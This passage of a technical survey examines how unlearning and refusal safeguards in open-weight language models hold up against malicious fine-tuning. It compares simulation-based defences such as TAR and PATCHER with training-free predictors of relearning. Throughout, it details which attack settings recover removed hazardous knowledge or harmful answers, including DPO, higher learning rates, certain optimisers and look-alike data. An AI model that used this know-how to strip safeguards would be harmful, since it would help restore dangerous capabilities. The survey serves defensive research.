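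The rate after malicious fine-tuning rose from 26.8% with one simulated step to 28.2% with three and 32.4% with five, so longer simulations didn't help. This is weak evidence against longer simulations, since five steps is still very short and the comparison covers only one unlearning method. The one-step row may also be mislabelled, because its image-quality scores are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for the same method without meta-unlearning.

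Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found the opposite over a wider range. Their method, TAR, simulates attacks of 64 steps and uses the first-order shortcut. It also measures harm at intermediate points in each run, for example every fourth step, so that one run stands in for several attacks of different lengths. When they trained models with simulated runs of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps and then attacked each model for 1,000 steps, the models trained with longer runs resisted for longer.

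TAR was used to remove hazardous knowledge from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Across 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the model's average accuracy on WMDP's biology questions was 35%, compared with 65% for RMU and 70% for the original model. TAR also lowered accuracy on general knowledge from 67% to 55%. Benign fine-tuning on economics texts raised accuracy on the biology questions only from 28% to 30%, while the model's economics scores improved by five points.

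The choice of L_harm mattered as much as the length of the run. When Tamirisa and colleagues used minus the attacker's prediction loss, the model learned to make that loss explode in the first few simulated steps, but the loss stayed low in later steps. When they instead used minus the entropy of the model's predictions, which is lowest when all possible next words are equally likely, the attacker's loss stayed high throughout the simulated run.

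TAR's resistance became unreliable beyond 500 steps, varying with the order of the attacker's data. This did not show up in the paper's first version because a software bug made the test attacks reuse data orders from training.

*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal) replaces the simulated run with a generator, a second network trained to produce harmful LoRA weights for the model. Training alternates between this network and the model, which learns to withstand those weights. Once the generator is good enough, it can produce a weight change without any fine-tuning steps, so the method is hard to compare with others by number of simulated steps. The computation moves into training the generator, and the approximation is only as good as the attacks the generator has learned to imitate. LoRA also limits the generated changes to a small set of directions, while an attacker who has the model can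 change every weight.

### Reusing a long run

A 64-step simulation before every update is already expensive, and real attacks can last for thousands of steps. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* introduces a method called PATCHER, which simulates longer runs but does so rarely. Like Booster, it protects refusals and doesn't remove knowledge. PATCHER repeats the following steps 15 times:

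1. Copy the current weights θ and fine-tune the copy on harmful examples for 300 steps.
2. Subtract θ from the result to get the displacement δ.
3. Train θ for 1,000 steps on safe answers to harmful prompts, adding the same δ to the current weights at each step.

The defence training minimises

β L_harm(θ + δ) + (1 − β) L_harm(θ),

where L_harm is the prediction loss on the safe answers and β is 0.5. This is ResAlign's objective without the penalty R, and with θ + δ in place of θ_FT. Because PATCHER holds δ fixed, the derivative of θ + δ with respect to θ is exactly the identity. The approximation lies in pretending that fine-tuning from the new θ would still produce the old δ.

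PATCHER's full procedure uses 4,500 simulated steps for 15,000 defence updates. Running a new 300-step simulation before every update would take 4.5 million steps. PATCHER still takes 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, partly because it must evaluate the model at both θ and θ + δ.

Reusing δ can work only if resistance to one displacement carries over to the next. The researchers found some evidence that it does. Although each simulated attack drew new random examples, the loss on safe answers rose progressively more slowly in later attacks than in earlier ones, and eventually more slowly than in a model with ordinary safety training.

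### What PATCHER's theory establishes

The paper has two propositions about the relative error of the first-order gradient. This error is the distance between the first-order gradient and the exact hypergradient, divided by the length of the exact hypergradient. If it is below 1, the two gradients point less than 90 degrees apart, so a small enough update using the first-order gradient reduces harm after fine-tuning.

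The first proposition concerns a simulation of T_sim steps that stands in for a real attack of T_real steps, where T_sim is no larger than T_real. It makes the following assumptions:

- Both runs use plain gradient descent, with the same data and learning rate η.
- L_FT is twice continuously differentiable, and its curvature is at most C in absolute value everywhere the runs go. L_harm has a similar limit S.
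- From step T_sim to step T_real, the gradient of L_FT is never more than G times as long as the gradient of L_harm.
- η is smaller than both 1/C and 1/(SG), and the exact hypergradient isn't zero.

The relative error is then at most

(1 − ηC)^(−T_real) × (1 − ηSG)^(−(T_real − T_sim)) − 1,

which for small η is approximately

η [C T_real + SG (T_real − T_sim)].

The term with T_real − T_sim is the error from stopping the simulation early, and it vanishes when the simulated and real runs are equally long. The term ηC T_real remains even then, because it comes from treating the derivative as the identity. In the paper's default attack, η is 10⁻⁵ and T_real is 2,000. If these were plain gradient descent steps, the bound for an equally long simulation would stay below 1 only if C were below about 35.

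The other proposition deals with reuse. It keeps the conditions on the losses, except the one involving G, and assumes that the simulated and real runs both last T steps. The defender calculates δ once and then takes k steps of plain gradient descent on L_harm(θ + δ), also with learning rate η. The learning rate must be below 1/C and 1/S, and the product

((1 + ηC)^T − 1) × ((1 − ηS)^(−k) − 1)

must be below 1. The relative error after k steps is then at most

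(1 − ηC)^(−T) − 1 + η²CSTk,

plus terms of order η³. Only the term η²CSTk depends on how long the defender reuses δ. It is roughly ηSk times as large as the error from the identity shortcut, so with η = 10⁻⁵ and k = 1,000, reuse adds less error than the shortcut as long as S is below 100.

The experiments don't satisfy these assumptions. They use AdamW for both the attacks and the defence. Because AdamW rescales each weight's update, a weight whose gradient is usually around 10⁻⁴ has an effective learning rate of about 0.1, or 10,000 times η. Terms that look tiny in the formulas could then be large. The real attack also uses different data from the simulation.

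### Does a longer simulation help?

The researchers tested simulations of different lengths on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. PATCHER gave little protection with 50 simulated steps. Protection improved quickly up to 300 steps and only slightly after that. The paper presents the improvement as support for its first proposition and suggests that the gains level off because the attacker's data differ from the defender's.

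The proposition fits this pattern poorly, though. Going from 50 to 300 simulated steps reduces the gap to a 2,000-step attack from 1,950 to 1,700, which lowers the approximate bound by at most 13%. The bound also keeps falling at the same rate until the simulation reaches 2,000 steps, whereas the observed gains had mostly ended by 300. This doesn't contradict the proposition, because the actual error needn't follow its upper bound. But the mismatch suggests that longer simulations help for some other reason, perhaps because a 50-step displacement is too small to train against.

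The results on reuse fit the theory better. The table shows, for three sets of test prompts, the percentage of harmful requests the model fulfilled after malicious fine-tuning.

| Defence steps per displacement | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.8 | 13.9 | 16.6 |
| 500 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 26.5 |

Reusing the same displacement δ for 500 defence steps worked almost as well as reusing it for 200, but reusing it for 1,000 was clearly worse. The main experiments still used 1,000. If every test ran for the same total number of defence steps, updating δ more often also exposed the model to more varied displacements. That variety may have helped, since variety in the simulated data accounted for most of the improvement in ResAlign.

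### How well PATCHER resists attacks

The main experiments compared PATCHER with ordinary safety training and three other defences. The attack was 2,000 steps of full fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful examples and mathematics problems.

| Method | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0 | 38.8 | 58.6 |
| Vaccine | 72.6 | 48.5 | 71.7 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 43.4 | 63.9 |
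| TAR | 91.2 | 79.6 | 93.5 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 18.1 | 26.5 |

Booster's single simulated step gave no advantage over ordinary safety training. TAR did much worse than either, but this probably isn't a fair test of its 64-step simulations. To keep compute similar, the researchers gave TAR only 250 updates, while Booster and ordinary safety training had 15,000. The models also started with no safety training, so TAR may not have had enough updates to learn to refuse.

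PATCHER's lead depends heavily on which model grades the answers. The figures above come from Qwen3-Max, a language model that scored each answer from 1 to 5, with only a 5 counting as harmful. By its scores, PATCHER reduced the rate of harmful answers by 59% compared with ordinary safety training, averaged over the three sets of prompts. When four other language models graded the answers, the reduction was only 22% to 27%. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, the average rate was 21.6% for ordinary safety training and 16.9% for PATCHER. PATCHER had the lowest average with every grader, so its ranking is more trustworthy than the size of its lead. A person who checked some of the answers agreed with 74% to 81% of those that Qwen3-Max marked as harmful.

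PATCHER also did worse when the real attack differed from the simulated ones. On one alternative set of harmful data, the AdvBench rate after fine-tuning was 71%, compared with 76% for ordinary safety training. With a learning rate five times higher than in the simulations, the average rate over the three sets of prompts was 64%, compared with 80%. Changing the optimiser could raise or lower the rate, which was 45% with RMSProp but only 4% with Muon. Muon was also a weak attack against ordinary safety training.

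PATCHER had almost no advantage over ordinary safety training when the attacker used DPO, a training loss that compares pairs of answers. In two such tests, its average rates were 44.6% and 42.1%, compared with 46.8% and 40.7% for ordinary safety training. Under DPO, the probability of safe answers fell sharply after about 500 steps, which hadn't happened with the loss used in the simulations. The researchers suggest training against several losses, optimisers and learning rates, as TAR and ResAlign partly do.

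Larger models were harder to protect. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, PATCHER's AdvBench rate after the default attack was 56%, compared with 91% for ordinary safety training.

Increasing β, the weight on harm after the simulated attack, steadily improved resistance. But at β = 1, which leaves out harm at the starting weights, the model sometimes produced incoherent answers. ResAlign also became unstable at β = 1, even though it uses the proximal derivative instead of the identity. The instability may therefore come from the objective the two methods share as much as from errors in either derivative.

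### Measuring the simulated displacement against a real one

PATCHER's results show whether the final model resists attacks, but not whether the simulated δ resembles a real one. Kang, Park and Ahn (2026) measured that resemblance directly in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, though for image protection rather than unlearning. Artists can add an almost invisible pattern to a picture before publishing it, and the provider of an image generator can train it to respond to such pictures with a high-contrast design instead of a usable edit. An attacker then fine-tunes the released generator to remove this response.

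But the computation is the same as for unlearning. The defender chooses θ, someone else fine-tunes from there, and the defender wants a loss to stay low at θ_FT. Here that loss measures how much of the protective response has disappeared, whereas in unlearning it measures how much harmful ability has returned. Kang and colleagues also use the first-order shortcut.

One method combines short and long simulations. Once per pass through the training data, it simulates an attack over the entire dataset and saves the resulting change in the weights. Before each defence update, it adds this saved change to the current weights and simulates three or five more attack steps from there. The saved change moves the model roughly to where a long attack might lead, and the short run adapts to the current weights. Setting the saved change to zero gives an ordinary short simulation for comparison.

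To test the simulations, they ran a real attack on Stable Diffusion 2.1 for 50 passes through a separate set of 73 Monet paintings. They calculated the cosine between the simulated and real displacements, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The last column gives the length of the simulated displacement divided by the length of the real one after ten passes.

| Simulation | Cosine after 2 passes | Cosine after 10 | Cosine after 50 | Length ratio after 10 |
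|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps, defender's guess at the attack loss | 0.252 | 0.168 | 0.051 | 0.044 |
| Full pass, defender's guess | 0.188 | 0.195 | 0.102 | 0.590 |
| Five steps, attacker's actual loss | 0.254 | 0.169 | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| Full pass, attacker's actual loss | 0.218 | 0.258 | 0.163 | 0.748 |

Even the best of these cosines corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. Scaling that simulated displacement to its best-fitting length and subtracting it from the real one would leave about 93% of the real displacement's squared length. The match is still far better than chance, since two random directions in a space of this size would have a cosine of around 0.0002. A few large blocks of weights can dominate the overall cosine. When Kang and colleagues compared the blocks separately, the median cosine for the full-pass simulation was between 0.51 and 0.54 for the first 20 passes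 of the attack.

Knowing the attacker's loss improved the full-pass simulation but made almost no difference to the five-step one, apparently because five steps are too few for the choice of loss to affect the weights much.

Kang and colleagues then compared models trained with and without the long displacement. Their protection score measures how much protecting a picture changes the way its edited version looks, so higher is better. A generator with no special training scores 0.225.

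| Training | Score before attack | Score after 20 passes | Image fidelity (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection only | 0.751 | 0.118 | 30.9 |
| With short simulation | 0.764 | 0.107 | 29.8 |
| With long simulation | 0.743 | 0.622 | 25.7 |

The short simulation did not help against this attack, which removed the protection within a single pass, as it did for the model trained with no simulated attacks. The long simulation preserved most of the protection for all 20 passes, but it also made the generator worse at reproducing ordinary, unprotected pictures. Its score on those pictures fell from 29.8 to 25.7 decibels, which means the average squared error was about 2.6 times as large. A second training run with the same settings kept a score of 0.495, so the size of the benefit varies, but both runs did far better than the short simulation.

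The improvement probably has more to do with the displacement's length than its direction. In the version used for training, which relied on the defender's guess at the attack loss, the cosines after ten passes were similar (0.168 for five steps and 0.195 for a full pass), but the full-pass displacement was 13 times as long. If length is what matters, a defender could do a short run and multiply its displacement by about ten, which would take much less computing. The paper's ablations don't test this, but they do show that a long displacement isn't enough by itself. Without a term that penalises reconstructions for getting too close to the unprotected picture, the score after the attack fell to 0.161.

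The attack was also fairly limited, because it changed only the encoder, the part of the generator that compresses pictures, and Kang and colleagues didn't tune it against their defence. After more than 20 passes, edits from the protected model degraded into shapeless texture, which the score can't distinguish from successful protection. An attacker can also train for longer or use a different method. In the 72 runs by Zloczower and colleagues, continued training weakened every defence tested.

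## Can recovery be predicted without any further training?

A developer choosing among dozens of unlearned models may not want to simulate fine-tuning on each one. A training-free predictor could rank the models by how much ability they will regain, or it could predict the amount for each model. Ranking is easier, but a score can have a perfect rank correlation with recovery even if fine-tuning restores nearly all the removed ability in every model. The developer needs the predicted amount to decide whether the best model is safe enough to release.

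### Distance in weight space

The simplest score is the distance between the original weights and the released weights θ. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied it in *From Dormant to Deleted*, using image classifiers small enough to retrain without the forget set as an exact control. In one experiment, the forget set was unusual pictures of aeroplanes. Several unlearning methods lowered accuracy on these pictures to around 50%, the same as the retrained model's. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone then raised the unlearned models' accuracy to nearly 100%, while the retrained model stayed at 50%.

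Siddiqui and colleagues compared twelve unlearning methods and found that models whose weights had moved further from the original generally regained less of the unlearned ability. There is a simple geometric argument for this. If unlearning moves the weights a distance of 100 and fine-tuning moves them by 5, they are still at least 95 away from the original. However, the model doesn't have to return to its original weights to regain the ability, because many other settings may also produce it.

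They also tried a second predictor, linear mode connectivity, which checks whether accuracy drops when the original model's weights are mixed with another model's in different proportions. Accuracy dropped between the original and the retrained model, but not between the original and the models that relearned most easily. Distance was the more reliable predictor. In language models, linear mode connectivity hardly works. *Distance Is Not Enough* found no such drop for any of 42 unlearned models, apart from those made by one pruning method.

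A more basic problem with distance is that a large edit need not be a useful one. The same paper added random noise to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which moved its weights by 404, close to the 443 from the paper's own unlearning method. The noisy model still answered 56.2% of WMDP's cybersecurity questions correctly, compared with 58.3% for the original, and its accuracy fell slightly after fine-tuning. It looked robust by distance and by change in accuracy, but only because it had forgotten almost nothing. A destructive edit can also look good. Deleting the largest 3% of certain weights in a small Llama model moved the weights twice as far as the paper's method did. The forgotten answers did not return, but the model's general ability had fallen to zero.

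Noise may still be useful for unlearning. One of the most resistant methods in the experiments by Siddiqui and colleagues added noise to every weight and then fine-tuned on the retain set, which repaired the model's ordinary abilities. But their most resistant models also had the lowest test accuracy.

### The Forget-Retain Alignment Gap

*Distance Is Not Enough* replaces distance with the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG). It covers the linear layers of a language model, where a weight W_ij carries a signal from input channel j to output i. The tester runs the original model on 128 short passages of forget data and 128 of retain data, and records the average strength of each channel's signal, f_j on the forget data and r_j on the retain data. Each weight then gets two importance values:

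F_ij = |W_ij| f_j / (r_j + ε)

K_ij = |W_ij| r_j / (f_j + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. F_ij is large for a big weight whose channel is much more active on the forget data, and K_ij is large for one whose channel is much more active on the data the model should keep. With D_ij for the square of the change that unlearning made to the weight, the score is

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(K, D),

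where each cosine treats all the weights in all the layers as one long vector. A high score means that unlearning changed the weights that matter for the forget set and left the others alone.

Suppose a model has two weights of size 1. The first weight's channel has strength 4 on forget data and 1 on retain data, and these strengths are swapped for the second weight. F is then (4, 0.25) and K is (0.25, 4). Changing only the first weight gives a FRAG of 0.94. Changing the second by the same amount as well lowers FRAG to zero, even though the weights have then moved 41% further. Random noise scores low for the same reason.

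Why should this predict relearning? For a linear layer with inputs x_j and outputs y_i, the gradient that fine-tuning follows is, for each example,

∂L_FT/∂W_ij = (∂L_FT/∂y_i) x_j.

If channel j's activation x_j is zero on the fine-tuning data, the gradient for its weight is also zero, so the weight keeps the value it had after unlearning. The fine-tuning loss is flat in that direction, and the proximal hypergradient also predicts that a defender's changes will last in such flat directions.

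The argument holds only to first order. Fine-tuning can activate a silent channel by changing earlier layers, or it can restore the knowledge through other weights. If the fine-tuning data include the forget set, the channels are active from the start. Adam also weakens the argument because it rescales updates, so a channel that is quiet but not silent offers less protection than it would under plain gradient descent.

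### How well does FRAG rank models?

The researchers tested FRAG on TOFU with Llama models of one and three billion parameters. They measured extraction strength, which is one minus the fraction of a forgotten answer that a tester must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. They then fine-tuned each model for one pass through the forget and retain data and recorded how much its extraction strength rose. They used 30 models from five unlearning methods, excluding any whose general ability had collapsed. One method was their own forget-retain pruning (FRP), which sets weights to zero if they have high F and low K. Since FRP nearly optimises the score, they calculated the rank correlations between the score and the rise both with and without FRP. A good predictor should have a correlation near −1.

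| Models | Distance | FRAG |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| 24 without FRP | −0.10 | −0.74 |
| One billion parameters, without FRP | −0.36 | −0.85 |
| Three billion parameters, without FRP | +0.13 | −0.71 |

These figures may overstate how well FRAG predicts recovery. The paper's appendix lists each model's FRAG score, distance and recovery. For the 24 models, the listed distances reproduce the distance correlations in the table, but the listed FRAG scores give a rank correlation with recovery of only about −0.3. Some scores tie after rounding, but even breaking the ties as favourably as possible doesn't bring the correlation below −0.4. The table's FRAG correlations may come from a different version of the scores.

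FRAG is also poor at distinguishing between dense methods, such as NPO and RMU, which change nearly every weight a little. On TOFU, these methods all scored below 0.02%, while a method that prunes whole neurons scored between 0.2% and 1.6% and FRP scored above 2%. FRAG can also rank the dense methods in badly the wrong order. For one forget set, RMU scored 0.016% and NPO 0.004%, but RMU's extraction strength rose by 0.646 after fine-tuning and NPO's by only 0.068. The paper acknowledges that FRAG separates selective edits from dense ones much better than it ranks the dense ones.

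FRAG can't predict how much ability will return, because it uses a cosine, which doesn't depend on the size of the edit. An edit a thousand times smaller, in the same proportions, would get the same score and leave the knowledge almost intact. Scores are also hard to compare between models. Neuron pruning scored 0.222 on one small model and 1.628 on a larger one, but extraction strength then rose by 0.122 on the small model and 0.206 on the larger one.

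The evidence is better for the underlying idea that placement matters. In two pruned models whose weights had moved almost equally far (86 and 89), extraction strength rose by 0.173 after neuron pruning and by 0.079 after FRP. The FRP model had somewhat lower general ability, but in a separate comparison at matched ability, FRP still regained only between about a fifth and a half as much as RMU.

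The correlation between score and recovery also depends on the importance formula. On the 15 smaller models, replacing activations with squared gradients changed the reported correlation from −0.92 to +0.57, so higher scores went with more recovery. A formula based on second derivatives gave −0.79, and one based on integrated gradients gave −0.84.

### Some fine-tuning runs reveal nothing

A predictor can only be as good as the fine-tuning used to check it. *Distance Is Not Enough* shows this in its appendix by fine-tuning the same models on different data and with different optimisers. The table gives extraction strength after one pass. The control model was not trained on the forget set before fine-tuning, and the last three rows use a learning rate ten times higher than the rows above.

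| Fine-tuning | Control | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| Retain data, AdamW | 0.059 | 0.039 | 0.097 | 0.099 |
| Forget data, AdamW | 0.066 | 0.038 | 0.093 | 0.090 |
| Both, AdamW | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| Both, plain gradient descent | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.091 | 0.064 |
| Both, AdamW | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |
| Both, Adagrad | 0.083 | 0.597 | 0.208 | 0.137 |

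RMU recovered more than any other model when tested with both kinds of data and a suitable optimiser, but it would appear to resist relearning in tests that used only retain data or only plain gradient descent. At the higher learning rate, AdamW damaged the models' general ability, which hid most of this recovery.

The paper excludes tests in which no model regained more than 0.10, and FRP has the lowest extraction strength of the unlearned models in all eight remaining tests. The exclusion is reasonable for comparing defences, but one of the excluded tests matters for FRAG. In that test, fine-tuning used only retain data, which is where the first-order argument should work best, yet extraction strength rose by 0.037 for FRP, 0.012 for NPO and 0.004 for RMU. In the paper's main comparison, which used other versions of the NPO and RMU models, the same test raised extraction strength by 0.190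 for NPO and 0.235 for RMU. So the result depends on the unlearning configuration as well as the fine-tuning.

### Activation-patching depth

Another approach is to check whether the knowledge remains in the model's internal states. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) introduced the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), which uses the original model as a decoder. The tester gives the original model a question and its answer, replaces its internal state at one layer with another model's state, and measures how far the log-probability of the answer falls. If it hardly falls, the substituted state still contains the information the original model uses to predict the answer.

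The tester does this at each layer with states from two models. Let a_l be the fall at layer l with states from a model trained without the forget set, and b_l the fall with states from the unlearned model. If unlearning erased the knowledge at that layer, b_l should be about as large as a_l. The score for one answer is

UDS = Σ a_l c_l / Σ a_l,

where c_l is b_l/a_l, limited to between 0 and 1, and the sums cover the layers with a_l above 0.05. A score of 0 means that the knowledge is intact, and 1 means that it is as absent as in the model that never had it.

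In one example, Lee and colleagues examined a model that had learned to prefer "I don't know" to the answer "historical fiction". At layer 13, a_l was 1.299 and b_l was 0.299, so c_l was 0.23. The full score was 0.209. The logit lens, which reads each layer directly through the original model's output layer, gave 0.801, suggesting that most of the knowledge was gone. Unlearning can distort the internal states enough to make this direct reading inaccurate, even though the original model's later layers can still interpret them.

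UDS strictly needs a third model, trained without the forget set, which developers of large models rarely have. Averaging b_l alone ranks models almost identically to full UDS (rank correlation 0.994), but the average no longer has a natural scale from 0 to 1.

Lee and colleagues compared 20 metrics on TOFU. They first checked how well each could distinguish 30 models trained with the forget set from 30 trained without it. They then fine-tuned 150 unlearned models on the forget set for one pass and compared the change in each metric, Δ_unl, with its change for the model that had never seen the forget set, Δ_ret. The relearning score is

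1 − |Δ_unl − Δ_ret| / (|Δ_unl| + |Δ_ret|),

averaged over the models that kept at least 80% of their general ability and that the metric itself classed as unlearned.

| Metric | Distinguishes trained from untrained (AUC) | Relearning score |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher information | 0.712 | 0.946 |
| UDS | 0.971 | 0.900 |
| Probability of paraphrased answers | 0.707 | 0.899 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.812 |
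| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.770 |
| Truth ratio (correct against wrong answers) | 0.947 | 0.234 |
| ROUGE (word overlap with the answer) | 0.722 | 0.203 |
| CKA (similarity of internal states) | 0.648 | 0.013 |

UDS ranked second of the 20 metrics on relearning and first overall. Lee and colleagues conclude that its value before fine-tuning strongly predicts lasting erasure, and that developers could skip some tests that involve further training. The relearning score doesn't support this, because it measures how stable a metric is rather than whether its earlier value predicts recovery. A metric that always returned the same number would get a perfect relearning score. ROUGE scores badly largely because the models' answers really do return, which changes its value. The evidence therefore supports using UDS to rank models by how much knowledge they still contain, but the comparison doesn't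 test whether that ranking matches later recovery, or how much ability a given UDS value implies.

### Testing an internal score against later recovery

*Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes this gap and tests a similar score, J-Access, against actual relearning. The tester asks questions that involve a forgotten author without naming the author, and keeps those where the model doesn't produce the name. A linear approximation of the later layers translates the model's intermediate states into words. The score is how often part of the name appears among the top ten words, rescaled so that the original model gets 1 and a model trained without the forget set gets 0. Of 398 public unlearned models, 85% scored higher than the model trained without the forget set.

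Song and colleagues then fine-tuned a selection of the models on questions about some of the forgotten authors and tested them on questions about others. Models with higher scores recovered faster and more fully, but the score didn't predict which facts would come back. When the researchers trained models to lower their J-Access, the score fell but the models recovered more after fine-tuning, apparently because the knowledge was still there and the test no longer detected it. A defender therefore can't simply substitute such a score for L_harm(θ_FT).

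A score can also correlate with recovery for uninteresting reasons. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) measured how much unlearning changed the model's Fisher information on the forget data (roughly, the average squared gradient for each weight). Across 11 unlearned versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, a larger change correlated with more recovery on WMDP (rank correlation 0.65), the opposite of what the distance argument would suggest. But three of the models had hardly changed, so they had nothing to regain. Another three regained almost nothing because they had collapsed, which showed up as a large change on ordinary encyclopaedia text. Ataee and Triantafillou therefore use the score to flag models for further tests, not to certify them.

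Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, estimate how much information about the forget set is shared between the internal states of the original and unlearned models. They report that this estimate correlates with vulnerability to known attacks that reconstruct the forgotten data. To compute it, they train two small classifiers on the internal states but leave the language model unchanged.

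### Relearning convergence delay

Relearning convergence delay sounds like another property of the unlearned weights, but measuring it requires fine-tuning. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, define it by training the model on the forget set and adding up how far it still is from full recovery at every step. If L_harm is minus the prediction loss on the forget set, θₜ the weights after t steps and θ* the fully relearned weights, the version they compute is

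RCD = Σ [L_harm(θ*) − L_harm(θₜ)],  for t = 0, 1, …, K.

A larger value means slower relearning, but the value also depends on the initial gap, since a model that starts with twice the gap and closes it at the same rate has twice the delay. The sum is calculated from a recovery that has already happened, so it measures relearning under one particular procedure rather than predicting it.

The theory does offer a link to properties of θ alone. Suppose the forget-set loss is convex, and let κ be its condition number at θ, the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian divided by the smallest. Tran and Woo prove that, for gradient descent with a step size of one over the largest eigenvalue,

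RCD ≤ κ [L_harm(θ*) − L_harm(θ)].

On a quadratic loss, each step closes at least a fraction 1/κ of the remaining gap, so the gaps add up to at most κ times the first one. With an initial gap of 2 and κ = 100, the delay is at most 200.

However, this is an upper bound on relearning time, and a defender needs a lower bound. If the whole gap lies along the steepest direction, one step closes it and the delay is only 2, whatever κ is. The bound is also hard to apply to neural networks because their losses aren't convex.

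Tran and Woo nevertheless use the bound to design an unlearning method. It combines gradient ascent with random noise repeatedly mixed into the weights, which is meant to increase κ. When image classifiers relearned by gradient descent, the method produced a long delay and kept accuracy close to that of a retrained model. When Stable Diffusion relearned with Adam, the effect reversed. Adding both components shortened the delay from 538 to 517 for ESD and from 530 to 507 for another method, SalUn, though the modified models produced fewer nude images at release. Tran and Woo attribute the reversal to Adam, but they didn't measure the same models with both optimisers, so the change of task could also explain it.

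## What happens when the real fine-tuning is longer or different?

A developer who uses any of these approximations has to assume before release what the later fine-tuning will look like. Whoever does the fine-tuning may train for longer, on other data or with other settings. In the tests of FRAG, changing the optimiser or the data was enough to change whether RMU seemed to relearn at all.

### Longer runs

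Zloczower and colleagues studied attackers who simply keep training. They first sorted fifteen defences by how each represents the future attacker during training, and found that four templates cover them all. Each template builds on an ordinary loss, L_align, that keeps the released model safe and useful.

| Template | What the defender minimises | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded perturbation | The largest L_align(θ + δ) over a limited set of δ, plus a capability loss | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
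| Information removal | L_align(θ) + βL_harm(θ) + αR_purge(θ) | RepNoise, part of KT-IPA |
| Simulated attack | L_align(θ) + λR(θ_sim) | MLAC, TAR, Booster, CTRAP, Antibody, part of KT-IPA |
| Coupling | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ) | SEAM, SDD |

R_purge scrambles the model's internal activations on harmful inputs. θ_sim stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and R penalises whatever the defender doesn't want to find there. L_couple ties the harmful ability to ordinary abilities, so that an attacker who improves one damages the other. (Some placements are debatable. The paper's table puts AntiDote under bounded perturbation, but its text describes AntiDote as a simulated attack.)

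The bounded-perturbation template is the neighbourhood approximation, and SAM is one instance of it. The simulated-attack template covers the simulation methods, from Booster's single step to TAR's 64. ResAlign isn't among the fifteen, but it also fits this template, because its proximal formula only changes how it differentiates a simulated run. The other two templates resemble training-free predictors because they rely on properties of the released weights, such as harmful and benign gradients that point in opposite directions, and don't estimate a fine-tuned endpoint.

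All four templates protect the model only near the released weights or along a short path from them, and nothing enforces the protection after release. Zloczower and colleagues therefore predicted that resistance would fade as training continued. They tested six defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) on Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr models with seven or eight billion parameters. They fine-tuned each defended model on the same 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. Each run lasted three passes through the examples, or 3,375 steps, and they tested the model at 21 points along the way. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a grader that scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how useful they would be, and capability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

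Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs, by 0.022 to 0.520, with an average increase of 0.372. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. The table shows how much other cases varied at the same learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at release | Harmfulness at end | Capability at release | Capability at end |
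|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2 | 0.013 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | – | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | – | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

VAA on Zephyr is the clearest exception. Its harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every learning rate, but the model was already much less capable at release than the undefended Zephyr, which scored 0.664. VAA on Qwen3 is one of the 72 increases. Its harmfulness reached 0.363, then fell as its capability dropped to about the level of guessing, which left the attacker with a nearly useless model.

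The study shows less about the effect of fine-tuning length than its design suggests. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same part of training as in the undefended model, so many of these defences failed before the two extra passes began. The study also doesn't test whether simulating a longer attack helps, because Booster and CTRAP each simulate only one step. PATCHER's resistance to a 2,000-step attack did improve as its simulations grew from 50 to 300 steps, but ResAlign's rate stayed low through 500 steps of benign fine-tuning even though its simulations last at most 30.

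The 72 runs also mostly concern refusals rather than unlearned knowledge. SAM unlearning was the only one of the six designed to remove knowledge, and Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to suppress harmful answers instead, so they tested no information-removal defence. They also used one seed and one dataset throughout.

### Different data

A simulation can also fail because it uses the wrong data. Yoon and colleagues found that the form of the sentences matters more than how close their topics are to the forgotten material. They measured similarity of form by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another, dividing by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracting the result from one. On TOFU, questions asking for the names of other authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the forgotten questions, compared with 0.23 for questions about other facts of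 the forgotten authors' lives.

In one comparison, training on the questions with similar form restored 80% of the forgotten names after 23 steps and 70% after 47, while training on the questions on the same topic restored none. A model never trained on the forgotten authors recovered no names from either dataset, so the fine-tuning data hadn't supplied the answers.

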